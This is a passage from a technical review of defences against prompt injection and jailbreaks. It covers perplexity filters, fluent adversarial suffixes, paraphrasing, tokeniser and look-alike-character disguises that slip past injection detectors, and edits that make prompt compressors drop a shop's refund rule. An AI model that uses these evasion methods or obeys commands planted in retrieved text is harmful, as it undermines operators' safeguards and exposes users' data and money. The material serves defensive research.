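Code and mathematics can set off a perplexity filter, and so can other harmless text. Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for non-English words, misspellings and odd symbols, especially in short prompts. Even a single typo can trigger the filter. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a GPT-2 perplexity of 137, and doubling the last letter raises it to 1,045.

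Identifiers are a problem for any scoring model because they are unpredictable. Some models store three digits as one token. If an order number is effectively random, each such token has 1,000 equally likely values and carries ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, so a window full of order numbers has a perplexity of about 1,000. The shop's assistant reads order lists, price tables and part numbers all day, so a threshold low enough to catch a half-covered suffix (403 in the table above) would also flag the shop's own records.

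In *Baseline Defenses*, the whole-text filter flagged about 6% of ordinary user instructions and the windowed filter about 9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on the scoring model. These rates are much higher than the 0.5% in Mura and colleagues' tests, mainly because the thresholds were set differently. Mura and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate on harmless prompts in advance, whereas the earlier *Baseline Defenses* took its threshold from a narrow set of English requests that had little in common with the instructions users type.

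A perplexity threshold can wrongly block even simple arithmetic problems. Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, put a perplexity filter in front of GPT-4 and ran four standard sets of test questions through it. The filter blocked 8.3% of the questions on average, but 18.6% of the school mathematics problems.

Adding length as a second feature, as Alon and Kamfonas did, is less promising for documents. It works for prompts because the strangest harmless ones are short, but a returns policy with a price table is both long and strange in places. Separate thresholds for emails, tables and code would probably help more, since Google's researchers doubt that one threshold and one window size can suit every topic. An application can also pass suspicious text to another defence instead of blocking it, as *Baseline Defenses* suggests, so that a false alarm causes some delay but doesn't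 lose the document.

### Fluent suffixes

This assumes that the search produces gibberish, but an attacker who knows about the filter can make the search favour probable tokens too. At first this seemed not to work. When the *Baseline Defenses* team added a penalty for perplexity, the attack almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one, and by then the suffix hardly worked better than no suffix. The researchers warned that better search programs might change this.

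Within months, newer programs were producing more fluent suffixes. The suffixes in *AutoDAN* (2023) have a perplexity of about 12, while the median for ordinary user prompts is 126. A filter had to flag more than 90% of harmless prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median of 23 for its fluent suffixes and 29,885 for suffixes from the older method. A filter that flags high perplexity cannot catch text with a lower perplexity than what users normally type. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found poisoned documents that were more fluent than the legitimate financial texts around them.

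A prompt with low average perplexity can still contain a few strange phrases, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity over a moving window. Mura and colleagues tested two attacks in which a language model rewrites and expands the harmful request. On Qwen-7B, their moving window cut the attacks' success rates from 57% and 70% to about 19% and 20%. But it cut the success rate of their own attack, which makes small changes to the wording of the request and adds no suffix, only from 87% to 84%. That attack's prompts were short and ordinary throughout, so they had no local peak in perplexity to detect.

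Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured how well windowed perplexity filters detect attacks when average perplexity can't distinguish them from harmless prompts. They collected 1,012 attacks from five search methods, most of which are designed to produce fluent text, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexities. This matching was designed to make whole-text perplexity no better than guessing, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51. The best windowed filter for each of six models scored between 0.77 and 0.91. So the window still helps against a mixture of fluent and unreadable attacks, but far less than against gibberish alone.

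### Adding up small deviations

A fluent suffix may be slightly unusual for many tokens in a row without being very unusual anywhere. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector for this pattern. At each position t, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average self-information that the model expects of the next token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v that could come next.

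The detector then compares this entropy with the typical entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator wrote. It subtracts the median and divides by a measure of spread to get a standardised deviation Zₜ, and keeps a running total that can never fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

The detector raises an alarm when the running total W reaches a threshold, say 8. One odd word with a deviation of 4 raises W to 4, and a few tokens of below-average entropy bring it back to zero. A suffix of 20 tokens with a deviation of only 0.5 each raises W to 10 and sets off the alarm.

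This detector had a higher F1 score than the best windowed filter on all six models (0.77 to 0.85, against 0.74 to 0.83), although on one model the lead was only 0.001. It was also better at locating the attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which it raised an alarm only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. An application that knows where the suffix starts could cut it out and keep the rest of the email.

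Most of the gain seems to come from the running total, not from entropy. When the researchers added up ordinary self-information in the same way on LLaMA-2-7B, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.87. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

The new detector lost its advantage on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers set the threshold on some attack methods and tested it on one they had left out, average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the new detector and 0.47 to 0.51 for the best window. These scores look worse than they are because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. For example, a detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.80 on equal numbers of each, but only 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts.

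Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested only suffixes in users' prompts and left retrieved documents to future work. Their baseline may be a weakness in documents, because the entropy of a system prompt is a poor guide to what is normal in an invoice, and a long table could build up a large total without any attack.

### Checking the result of the attack

Even with a fluent suffix, the attacker needs the model to produce something harmful, and a detector can check the output for that instead. *Logit-Gap Steering* also tested a guard model that read the main model's answers. Across 13 models, the guard reduced the success rates of three attacks from 54–77% to 6–18%. The fluent suffixes lost the advantage they had against the input filter.

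An agent's harmful output is often a tool call, which may look innocent on its own. Google's researchers therefore gave a second model the user's request and the proposed tool call, but not the retrieved text, and asked whether the call was plausible. This was the strongest defence they tested. In the shop, an email sending customer records to an outside address would not fit a worker's request to check a refund. But the check could miss a refund to the wrong customer, because the request was about a refund.

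### Rewriting the text before the model reads it

Optimised suffixes are often fragile because they depend on particular tokens in a particular order. An application can disrupt them by having another language model paraphrase incoming text. The paraphrase should keep the meaningful text and drop the rest, so the application doesn't have to decide whether the text is an attack.

*Baseline Defenses* used ChatGPT to paraphrase prompts for three small models. On Vicuna-7B, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Alpaca-7B, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model answered 95% of harmful requests even without a suffix. Paraphrasing can remove the suffix, but it does not make a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless prompts by about 10% to 15%.

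A milder method splits words into smaller tokens and leaves the text unchanged. On Vicuna, this lowered the attack's success rate only to 52%. It also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded without a suffix from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokens.

In Google's tests, paraphrasing worked better on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it cut the success rate of machine-found suffixes from 99% to under 1%, and that of one natural-language attack from 88% to 36%, with no loss of quality in email summaries. On Gemini 2.0, the researchers found it only marginally successful. A faithful paraphrase may preserve the meaning of a readable command.

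Paraphrasing also adds delay, because the main model has to wait for the paraphrase, whereas a classifier can run alongside it. It also loses information. A paraphrase of the returns policy might drop the exception for opened coffee machines, and Google's researchers acknowledge that their summaries may not show how much paraphrasing harms detailed text. The paraphraser can be attacked too. *Baseline Defenses* reports using a search program to make a paraphrasing model copy out a 10-token adversarial string intact, though this was done with full access to the model, which an outside attacker usually lacks.

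SecurityLingua leaves the prompt unaltered. Li and colleagues trained this small prompt compressor on about 221,000 examples to extract the underlying request from a prompt. It estimates the probability that each word belongs to that request and keeps those above 0.5. A long role-play story might shrink to one line about selling illegal goods. The application adds that line to the system prompt as the user's intent, and the main model receives it with the full original prompt. If the request is harmful, the main model can then recognise and refuse it.

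Li and colleagues compared several defences, including a perplexity filter and SecurityLingua, on four kinds of jailbreak and three models, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average attack success rate was 35% with no defence, 21% with the perplexity filter and 1% with SecurityLingua. The two defences differed most on an attack that combines a long template with a searched suffix. It succeeded between 62% and 73% of the time against the perplexity filter, probably because the template diluted the suffix's effect on perplexity, and at most 5% of the time against SecurityLingua.

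SecurityLingua added an average of 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt, while two defences that check many altered copies of each prompt added about 4,300 and 9,000 tokens. GPT-4 refused none of the harmless test questions and answered slightly more of them correctly than without the defence. These are good results, but the target models are old, and the researchers did not report attacks aimed at the compressor.

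They also tested only prompts from users, and the design does not carry over safely to documents. If the application ran SecurityLingua on the supplier's email, the compressor might extract the planted command. The application would then copy that command into the system prompt, which the main model gives the highest priority, and attribute it to the support worker. To use the method on retrieved text, a developer would at least have to label the extracted line as outside text and keep it out of the system prompt. Li and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

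## Altered characters that a detector and a model read differently

A disguised command may look almost normal, unlike an optimised suffix. The attacker writes an ordinary instruction and changes a few characters, perhaps by misspelling a word or replacing a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. The main model may still follow the instruction while the detector scores the altered text as harmless. This can happen because they split the same characters into different tokens, or because only the main model has learned to handle unusual tokens.

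### How a tokeniser splits a word

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a model processes it. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokeniser builds rarer words from several tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe three common tokenisation schemes in *TokSuite*.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in its training text. It splits a new word by applying those merges in the order it learned them. WordPiece also merges pairs, but it picks the pair that most raises the probability of the training text. It splits a new word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start, then repeating this on the remainder. Unigram starts with a large vocabulary and discards the tokens whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text. Each remaining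 token has a probability, and Unigram chooses the split whose tokens' probabilities have the highest product.

Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters and the entries ee, ff, co, ffee, coffee, fee and cof, which BPE learned in that order. All three schemes can turn "coffee" into one token. If a customer types "cofee", they have to split it into several tokens because the vocabulary has no entry for that spelling.

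| Scheme | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | Merges e with e, c with o, then f with ee | co, fee |
| WordPiece | Takes cof, the longest match at the start, then ee | cof, ee |
| Unigram | Prefers co, fee (0.004 × 0.002 = 0.000008) to cof, ee (0.0001 × 0.0005 = 0.00000005) | co, fee |

The familiar token is gone in every case, and under two of the schemes the text now seems to mention a fee. The model may have learned little about some of the pieces because they were so rare in training, a problem that *LiteToken* (2026) describes. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the disruption across five tokeniser families in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, each replacement changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

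A large model can often recover the meaning anyway. Its training data contained many misspellings, and the words "refund" and "machine" nearby make "cofee" easy to guess. Tao and colleagues found that 18 generative language models degraded more gently than the smaller models that turn sentences into vectors for search, although the two kinds had to be measured differently. Size doesn't help with every alteration. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters with the same tokeniser, and the models lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy on altered text. Larger size helped mainly with typing errors and similar noise. Since many injection detectors have well under a billion parameters, a misspelling is more likely to defeat the detector than the model it protects.

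### Two versions of one text

*TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that small alterations to text misled some classifiers that used BPE or WordPiece but none that used Unigram. The intended reader could still understand the altered text.

The tokeniser is only one source of such failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, describes the general problem as a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read. Sometimes the detector and the model receive different text, as when the application cuts off the detector's copy of a long email or decodes a passage after the scan. In other cases they receive the same text but interpret it differently, because they split it into different tokens or because the detector was trained on little text in that language or encoding.

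A detector may also recover the meaning and still return the wrong verdict. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this from a failure to recover the meaning. The researchers train a simple classifier on a detector's internal activity as it processes harmful and harmless plain text, then apply the classifier, without retraining, to the detector's activity on encoded text. If the classifier still separates harmful from harmless text, the detector has recovered the content but hasn't acted on it. Cleaning up the text would then probably help less than training the detector to give the right verdict.

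*Hiding in Plain Floats* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the attacker sent content as numerical data and the inspected text held no readable payload. However, checking that the numbers made sense stopped the attack.

### Normalising the text

Normalisation converts different versions of a text into one standard form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four such forms. NFC and NFD unify encodings that count as the same text, such as é stored as one character or as an e followed by an accent. NFKC and NFKD, which the Consortium suggests for loose matching, also remove stylistic differences, so a circled letter becomes an ordinary one. None of the four turns a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because they are different letters. A security filter therefore needs a separate table to match look-alike letters.

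In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for a detector of AI-written text. It replaces look-alike characters, applies NFKD normalization, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The table shows how much altered AI text the detector caught when it was allowed to flag 1% of human writing.

| Training text | Text to be scored | Caught: look-alike letters | Caught: invisible spaces |
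|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | As received | 11% | 1% |
| As collected | As received | 86% | 74% |
| As collected | Normalised | 97% | 97% |

The final figure equals the detector's rate on unaltered AI text, so the filter removed the effect of both alterations. The filter made little difference to the other ten kinds of attack tested, including paraphrase. Normalising the training text turns altered examples into copies of the originals, so a detector trained that way has almost no protection if altered text reaches it unnormalised. The researchers saw the same two weaknesses in a detector that needs no training, which suggests operators can add the filter to existing detectors. Their tests used only English and did not involve prompt injection.

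*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) covers injection in web pages that a search step retrieves. Normalisation lowered the attacks' success and added less than 0.5% to processing time, but it could miss look-alike characters inside code blocks. Sanitising the pages as they entered the store worked better and added 3.1%. Combining all the defences worked best.

Altered spelling needs further clean-up rules. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) puts a clean-up step in front of a Polish classifier for harmful content. The step replaces look-alike characters, repairs spacing inside words, collapses repeated letters and turns digits that stand for letters back into letters. Across six kinds of alteration, the share of predictions that changed fell from 8.7% to 3.0%, and for look-alikes from 5.5% to zero. The researchers generated all the alterations themselves and used three of the six kinds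 in training, so an attacker who adapts to the clean-up would probably do better.

### What normalisation destroys

Accents distinguish words in many languages. In Polish, *sąd* is a court and *sad* is an orchard, so a filter that strips accents merges them. Górski and colleagues do not try to restore missing accents because their clean-up step would have to guess which word was meant. The step also leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. Without such exceptions, a rule that turns digits into letters could change part number B055 into BOSS, and a spelling corrector could change the surname Smyth to Smith. Similarly, NFKC turns 10² into 102.

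Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses one to separate parts of a word, and some emoji consist of several symbols joined by another invisible character. Mady and colleagues delete every invisible formatting character, whereas *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends targeting only the ones that hidden encodings use. The narrower rule is better for a shop with customers in several countries, though somebody has to update it when attackers switch characters.

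A filter that collapses spaces can break code in languages such as Python, where indentation carries meaning. These losses matter much less if the application normalises only a copy for the detector and gives the main model the original. Merging two Polish words might then cause a false alarm, but it would not cause a refund to go to the wrong customer.

### Scanning the version that the model receives

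Microsoft's *Using Unicode Normalization to Represent Strings* says security checks should usually come after normalisation, because normalisation can change the text. If the shop's application scans the supplier's email before normalising it, the main model may receive a plain command that the detector never scored. Decoding, text extraction and any other step that changes the wording can create the same problem, so a detector belongs after the last of these steps.

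This conflicts with giving the detector a cleaned copy and the model the original. The usual compromise is to scan both versions. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and normalised versions and raising an alert when normalisation has removed control or formatting characters. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) checks 93 patterns against four versions of each input: the original, a normalised one, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. Scanning more versions can catch more disguised commands but can also raise more false alarms.

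Altered characters can also make an attack easier to detect. *Broken-Token* (2025) measures the average number of characters per token, which falls when a BPE tokeniser breaks up unfamiliar text. In the invented vocabulary above, "coffee" has 6 characters per token and "cofee" has 2.5. The method separated encoded and ciphered text from ordinary language almost perfectly, and more accurately than a perplexity filter. However, a single misspelling in a long email would barely change the average, and foreign names also lower it because an English tokeniser breaks them into short pieces.

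A detector and a model that receive identical text may still split it into tokens differently. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, avoids this because it needs no second tokeniser. PIShield lacks this advantage because it reads a separate model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 at stopping jailbreaks, and that combining a probe with a small separate classifier worked best. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the computation a probe needs at about a millionth of that needed by a separate language model acting as monitor. Operators who rent a model through an interface usually can't reach its internal activity, so probes are mostly available to model providers and people who run open models.

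### Changing the tokeniser

A detector's model is trained on one tokeniser's vocabulary, so replacing the tokeniser normally means replacing the detector too. Schulz and colleagues avoided this by splitting the text with a Unigram tokeniser first and then translating the pieces into the tokens that the existing classifier uses. Across six classifiers for injection, spam and toxic language, this cut the average success rate of their attack from 33% to 13%. For the two injection classifiers, the rate fell from 2.1% to zero in one and from 11.9% to 0.2% in the other.

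A Unigram tokeniser does not guarantee a good detector. The Unigram injection classifier in the same tests resisted every alteration but caught only 36% of the attacks in their original form, compared with 62% and 59% for the other two. The detector that Mady and colleagues used also has a Unigram tokeniser, and look-alike letters still defeated it when the text was not normalised.

Another option is to give up multi-letter tokens. Tao and colleagues trained four models in the same way, one of which processes single characters. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, that model kept 70% of its score on a sentence-comparison task, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Altıntaş and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers. With typing errors and other noise in the text, the byte-level model lost 14% of its accuracy in English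 and 18% in four other languages, while the averages for all the models were 15% and 21%.

The drawback of a byte-level tokeniser is that it needs nearly five times as many tokens as Gemma-2's for the same text, judging by how much text Altıntaş and colleagues could fit into 100 billion tokens with each. A detector limited to 512 byte-level tokens would cover about 85 English words, and fewer in scripts that use two or three bytes per character. It would have to process much of a returns policy in separate pieces.

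Decorative Unicode lettering reduced accuracy by 53% on average in the same tests, but by only 11% for the model whose tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation. Building normalisation into the tokeniser has a different drawback, which is that the model can't reproduce the original lettering because it never receives it.

### Training on noisy text

Developers can instead teach a detector to recognise altered words. Tao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on noisy film reviews to tell good reviews from bad ones. The training raised its accuracy by 19% when 30% of the characters were wrong, with no loss on clean reviews. Detecting injections is harder because the detector must learn to read altered text without treating the alteration as proof of an attack.

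Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tried to prevent that mistake by altering both harmful and harmless examples. Their small Russian and English detector flagged 5.3% of a set of harmless Russian requests before alteration and 13.9% after. The share of harmful requests it missed rose from 4.1% to 12.3%. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, reducing one of these errors repeatedly increased the other. A larger model might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

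The detector's false alarm rate was highest for Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, a mistake that honest people make. It flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed this way. An earlier version had missed 67.5% of the harmful ones, partly because the training examples converted a few characters differently from the test. After the researchers corrected this and rebalanced the examples, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Training on one alteration therefore may not protect against a slightly different one.

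### What remains after the disguise is gone

If x is a plain command, x′ its disguised version and N a normalisation step that undoes the disguise, then N(x′) = N(x). A detector D that scores only the normalised text must give both the same score:

D(N(x′)) = D(N(x)).

Perfect normalisation therefore makes the detector only as good on disguised commands as it is on plain ones. If an attacker disguised Biswas's harmlessly worded instructions and the shop's application restored every character, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 would still miss 69% of them.

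These remedies only help when the text is disguised. Mady and colleagues found that normalisation left their detector's results on unaltered collections the same to four decimal places. Nor would it help against a forged label, a false statement about the refund limit or an accurate email that pushes the returns policy out of the search results.

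## Edits that make a prompt compressor delete the wrong words

The shop's application could restore every disguised character in the supplier's email, find no command there, and still lose the manager's £200 rule in the next step, when the prompt compressor shortens everything the assistant has gathered. The compressor decides what to cut by scoring the text. The supplier wrote part of that text, so they have some influence over the scores.

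### How a compressor chooses what to keep

A hard compressor scores each token, keeps the highest-scoring ones up to a fixed budget, and deletes the rest. Selective Context, the method from *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, scores tokens by their self-information. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which a surprising symbol carries more information than an expected one.

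The most surprising words aren't always the most important. Suppose a returns policy says "Do not refund opened coffee machines", and a small language model gives the six words surprise scores of 5, 0.7, 6, 7, 4 and 0.5 nats. A compressor that keeps the four highest-scoring words outputs "Do refund opened coffee", which reverses the rule. "Not" scores only 0.7 because the model gave it a probability of one half after "Do". A compressor that scores whole phrases is more likely to keep "Do not" together.

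This problem affects agents more than ordinary chatbots. *AGORA* (2026) reports that self-information gives its lowest rankings to the tokens that carry the meaning of an agent's actions, so its own compressor keeps or drops whole steps of the agent's history. *Control Under Compression* (2026) tested a general-purpose token compressor and found that it did not reliably preserve the interface through which an agent calls its tools.

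Some newer compressors, such as LLMLingua-2, learn which tokens to keep from training examples, so their choices depend on what those examples treat as important. Li and colleagues trained SecurityLingua for security, but general-purpose compressors are not trained for it, and they may also do badly on text unlike their training data. *Lost in Compression*, an audit in ten languages, found that learned compressors trained on English damage other languages disproportionately. Those languages already need 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Compressors that score words by self-information might have the opposite bias. Alon and Kamfonas found that GPT-2 gives non-English words high scores, so such a compressor could keep a non-English email and delete an English rule.

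Soft compression replaces the text with a short series of learned vectors. The ICAE method produces them with a separate encoder, while AutoCompressors uses the language model itself. The vectors tend to lose detail. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) found that they kept the general content of a passage better than its specifics, and in one sample passage they kept the beginning better than the end. *500xCompressor* (2024) measures the loss with questions whose answers are exact phrases from the original text, which could test for a detail like the £200 figure. Soft compression also leaves no text for a content-based detector to read if the detector is placed after the compressor.

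Compression can cause harm even without an attacker. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025), every compression method led models to make up more facts, mainly because the compressed prompt had lost information. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compressing the context can weaken a model's refusals, much as a jailbreak does. Its explanation is that compressors are designed to preserve meaning, and the internal signals that trigger a refusal may fade in the process.

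### A rule that loses its place in a shared budget

Suppose the compressor has a budget of 50 tokens. The manager's rule takes 20 tokens, each scoring 4 nats. The supplier's email has 200 tokens, of which 30 score above 4 and the rest below. The compressor keeps those 30 and has just enough room for the rule. The supplier then rewords the email so that 20 more of its tokens score above 4.

| | Original email | Reworded email |
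|---|---|---|
| Email tokens scoring above 4 | 30 | 50 |
| Email tokens kept | 30 | 50 |
| Rule tokens kept | 20 | 0 |

The email now fills the whole budget, and the compressor drops a rule that nobody edited. If n email tokens score above 4, the number of rule tokens that survive is

min(20, max(0, 50 − n)).

When n is 40, ten tokens remain, and they may not make sense without the others. The tokens of a real rule would have different scores, so the compressor would delete the rule's most predictable words first.

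A perplexity filter would probably pass the reworded email. If the 20 changed tokens rise from 3.5 to 4.5 nats each, the email's average rises from 3 to 3.1 nats and its perplexity from 20 to 22. Even a 20-token window covering exactly the changed tokens has a perplexity of only 90, far below the 403 of the window half filled with an optimised suffix. The filter compares the email with a fixed threshold, but the compressor compares it with the rest of the prompt, so the supplier only needs the changed tokens to score higher than the rule.

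The supplier may not need to write anything unusual. Each three-digit token in a random order number carries about 6.9 nats, so a delivery list with 50 such tokens could fill the budget on its own. An honest supplier's list would do the same damage, so it is hard to call the text malicious.

This compressor favours improbable text, so an optimised suffix that got past the filter would be among the last things it cut. An application that uses both the filter and the compressor may block the most improbable text and then give priority to the most improbable text that remains. A separate budget for trusted text would at least keep the email from competing with the rule for space.

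### Tests on passages and product descriptions

In *CompressionAttack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can use small edits to influence what real compressors delete. The attacker cannot see inside the main model and changes only public text that an agent might retrieve. The words at risk of deletion are in the edited text itself, such as the answer to a question or a product's selling points, so these experiments don't test whether an email can make a compressor delete a rule someone else wrote.

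For question answering, the researchers edited Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, but not the questions. They counted an attack as a success whenever the model's answer changed. For the other task, they built 200 sets of five descriptions, with half the sets describing products and half describing software tools, and asked the model which item was best. The attacker tried either to promote a chosen item or to demote the model's favourite.

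The attacker made three kinds of edits: respelling or splitting words; using synonyms, punctuation or linking words; and changing the adjectives and adverbs around key terms. The attacker used an ordinary language model to find words likely to be near the compressor's cut-off, and rejected edits that changed the text too much. The table shows results for two hard compressors, Selective Context and LLMLingua, which both score text by how improbable it is. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

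| Success rate | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: compression without attack | 16% | 13% |
| Questions: best conventional injection | 24% | 19% |
| Questions: edits aimed at the compressor | 73–80% | 55–62% |
| Choices: compression without attack | 24% | 19% |
| Choices: best conventional injection | 41% | 36% |
| Choices: promoting an item | 65–70% | 63–69% |
| Choices: demoting the favourite | 95–98% | 92–98% |

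Averaged over both compressors and all the edits, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on questions and 82% on choices. When Liu and colleagues instead changed random characters in the target words, the success rate on questions was only 19% and 15%, barely above the rates without an attack. Garbled words alone therefore do not explain the attack's success, and the choice of edit seems to matter a great deal.

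The demotion results look stronger than they are. A model picking at random among five items would switch from its earlier choice 80% of the time, so an edit that merely made the model's choice random would score well. Promotion is a better test of control because a random choice would be the attacker's item only 20% of the time.

Against soft compression, the attack changed up to 86% of answers with ICAE and 98% with AutoCompressors. It demoted the favourite in 80% to 96% of cases but promoted the chosen item in only 35% to 46%, so corrupting the vectors is apparently easier than steering them toward a particular item. Finding these edits took less than half a minute on one graphics processor, but the search used the compressor's internal vectors, so an attacker would need a copy of the compressor or something close to it.

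### Weaker effects on some larger models

Liu and colleagues write that the attack is weaker on larger models and that it succeeded less than half the time on Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Their detailed results for questions only partly support this.

| Main model | Selective Context | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73–80% | 55–62% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72–78% | 52–60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44–49% | 41–45% |
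| Qwen3-32B | 40–41% | 39–41% |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters within the Llama family lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted far better than the much larger Llama, so model family matters more than size here. A model might also know an answer from Wikipedia without reading the passage, which would hide some of the damage, but this would not help a shop because no model has memorised its manager's £200 rule.

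On choices, demotion still worked at least 84% of the time on every model. Promotion worked 63–70% of the time on Llama-3-8B, but only 48–59% on Qwen3-32B. A stronger model may be able to fill in a missing word from its neighbours, but it can't easily recover a product's selling point once the compressor has removed it. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a better main model would still receive only the text that the compressor keeps.

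The researchers also tried the attack in two working agents. In Cline, a coding assistant, an edited tool description led the agent to pick a different image-recognition model and justify the choice fluently. In an agent built with LangChain and Ollama, edited web pages changed the recommended phone from an iPhone 15 Pro to a Galaxy S24 Ultra. These are demonstrations rather than measurements, and the researchers added the compressor to both agents themselves. That setup is realistic, since LangChain, LlamaIndex and Microsoft's Prompt Flow offer compression, but the examples don't show how many deployed agents use compression.

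### Low detection rates and a doubtful explanation

Liu and colleagues then ran a perplexity filter over the edited texts. It flagged the following shares of the edits aimed at hard compressors.

| Attacker's aim | Respelled or split words | Synonyms, punctuation and linking words | Changed adjectives and adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an answer | 1.8% | 2.5% | Not tested |
| Promote an item | 3.6% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
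| Demote the favourite | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros make sense because this type of compressor deletes predictable words. An attacker who wants a word deleted has to make it more predictable, which also makes it less likely to trigger a perplexity alarm. Making a word surprising enough to be kept has the opposite effect. To suppress a word, the attack therefore searches for a variant with lower perplexity than the last token the compressor would keep.

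The printed examples don't fit the explanation that the compressor drops words because the edits make them more predictable. In one, a passage mentions a sum of $5 million, and the attacker inserts stray letters into the number. The compressed text no longer contains the sum, and the model replies that the passage doesn't give the answer. But stray letters, like typos, normally make a word less predictable. The number may disappear because the tokeniser breaks it into pieces and the compressor drops some of them, or because the odd pieces survive and take the place of useful words nearby.

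The rates are also inconclusive. Attacks on questions also aim to remove information, and the filter flagged a few of those. The demotion edits changed the text less than the promotion edits. For respelled words, the similarity score was 0.97 for demotion and 0.90 for promotion. For synonyms and similar edits, it was 0.89 for demotion and 0.67 for promotion. Smaller edits would be harder to detect even if they made the text more surprising.

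Dilution could also account for the zeros. The researchers computed perplexity over each whole input, so a few odd spellings in a long description would barely change it. A windowed filter could help distinguish the two explanations, because odd spellings would leave a local peak in perplexity and edits that made words predictable would not. Nobody has run that test, so although the search was meant to make words predictable, this has not been shown to be why the filter failed.

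Liu and colleagues write that they computed GPT-2's perplexity with a tokeniser that OpenAI made for later models. GPT-2 has a different vocabulary, so it can't score those tokens directly. This makes the exact percentages somewhat uncertain, though the effect may be small if the researchers used the other tokeniser only to count tokens.

Other defences did little better. StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to ignore commands in outside data, caught about 10% or less of the edited texts. This is unsurprising, since a synonym in a product description is not a command. The language models used as judges, GPT-4o-mini in one version of the paper and GPT-5 in another, also flagged mostly under 10%.

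Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rates for these detectors, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A judge that flags 8% of edited descriptions is useless if it also flags 8% of untouched ones. A filter that catches 0% may be unable to detect the attack, or its threshold may be too high. Still, these detectors, as configured, would have let nearly all of the edits through.

Normalising the text can repair inserted spaces and look-alike letters, but it can't undo a synonym. In a separate test, synonyms alone changed 53% of the answers, and each of the resulting texts may be good English.

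### Loss that an attacker adds

The researchers later revised the paper as *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (2025), which defines adversarial information loss as the distortion under attack minus the distortion that compression causes anyway. If D(x) is the average distance between the right answer and the model's answer after compressing a prompt x, and x′ is the prompt with the attacker's edits, then

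adversarial information loss = D(x′) − D(x).

In the first version's figures, subtracting the changes caused by compression alone reverses the ranking of the two compressors. With AutoCompressors, the best attack changed 98% of answers, but compression alone changed 38%, which leaves 60 percentage points for the attack. With ICAE, the rates were 86% and 16%, which leaves 70.

Adversarial information loss can include damage that the compressor didn't cause. Suppose that, without compression, a model gets 5% of answers wrong on the original passages and 15% wrong on the edited ones. With compression, the rates are 16% and 80%. The adversarial information loss is 80 − 16 = 64 points, but the edits cause 10 points of damage even without compression, so only 54 points depend on the compressor. An operator needs all four error rates to know whether to fix the compressor or the model.

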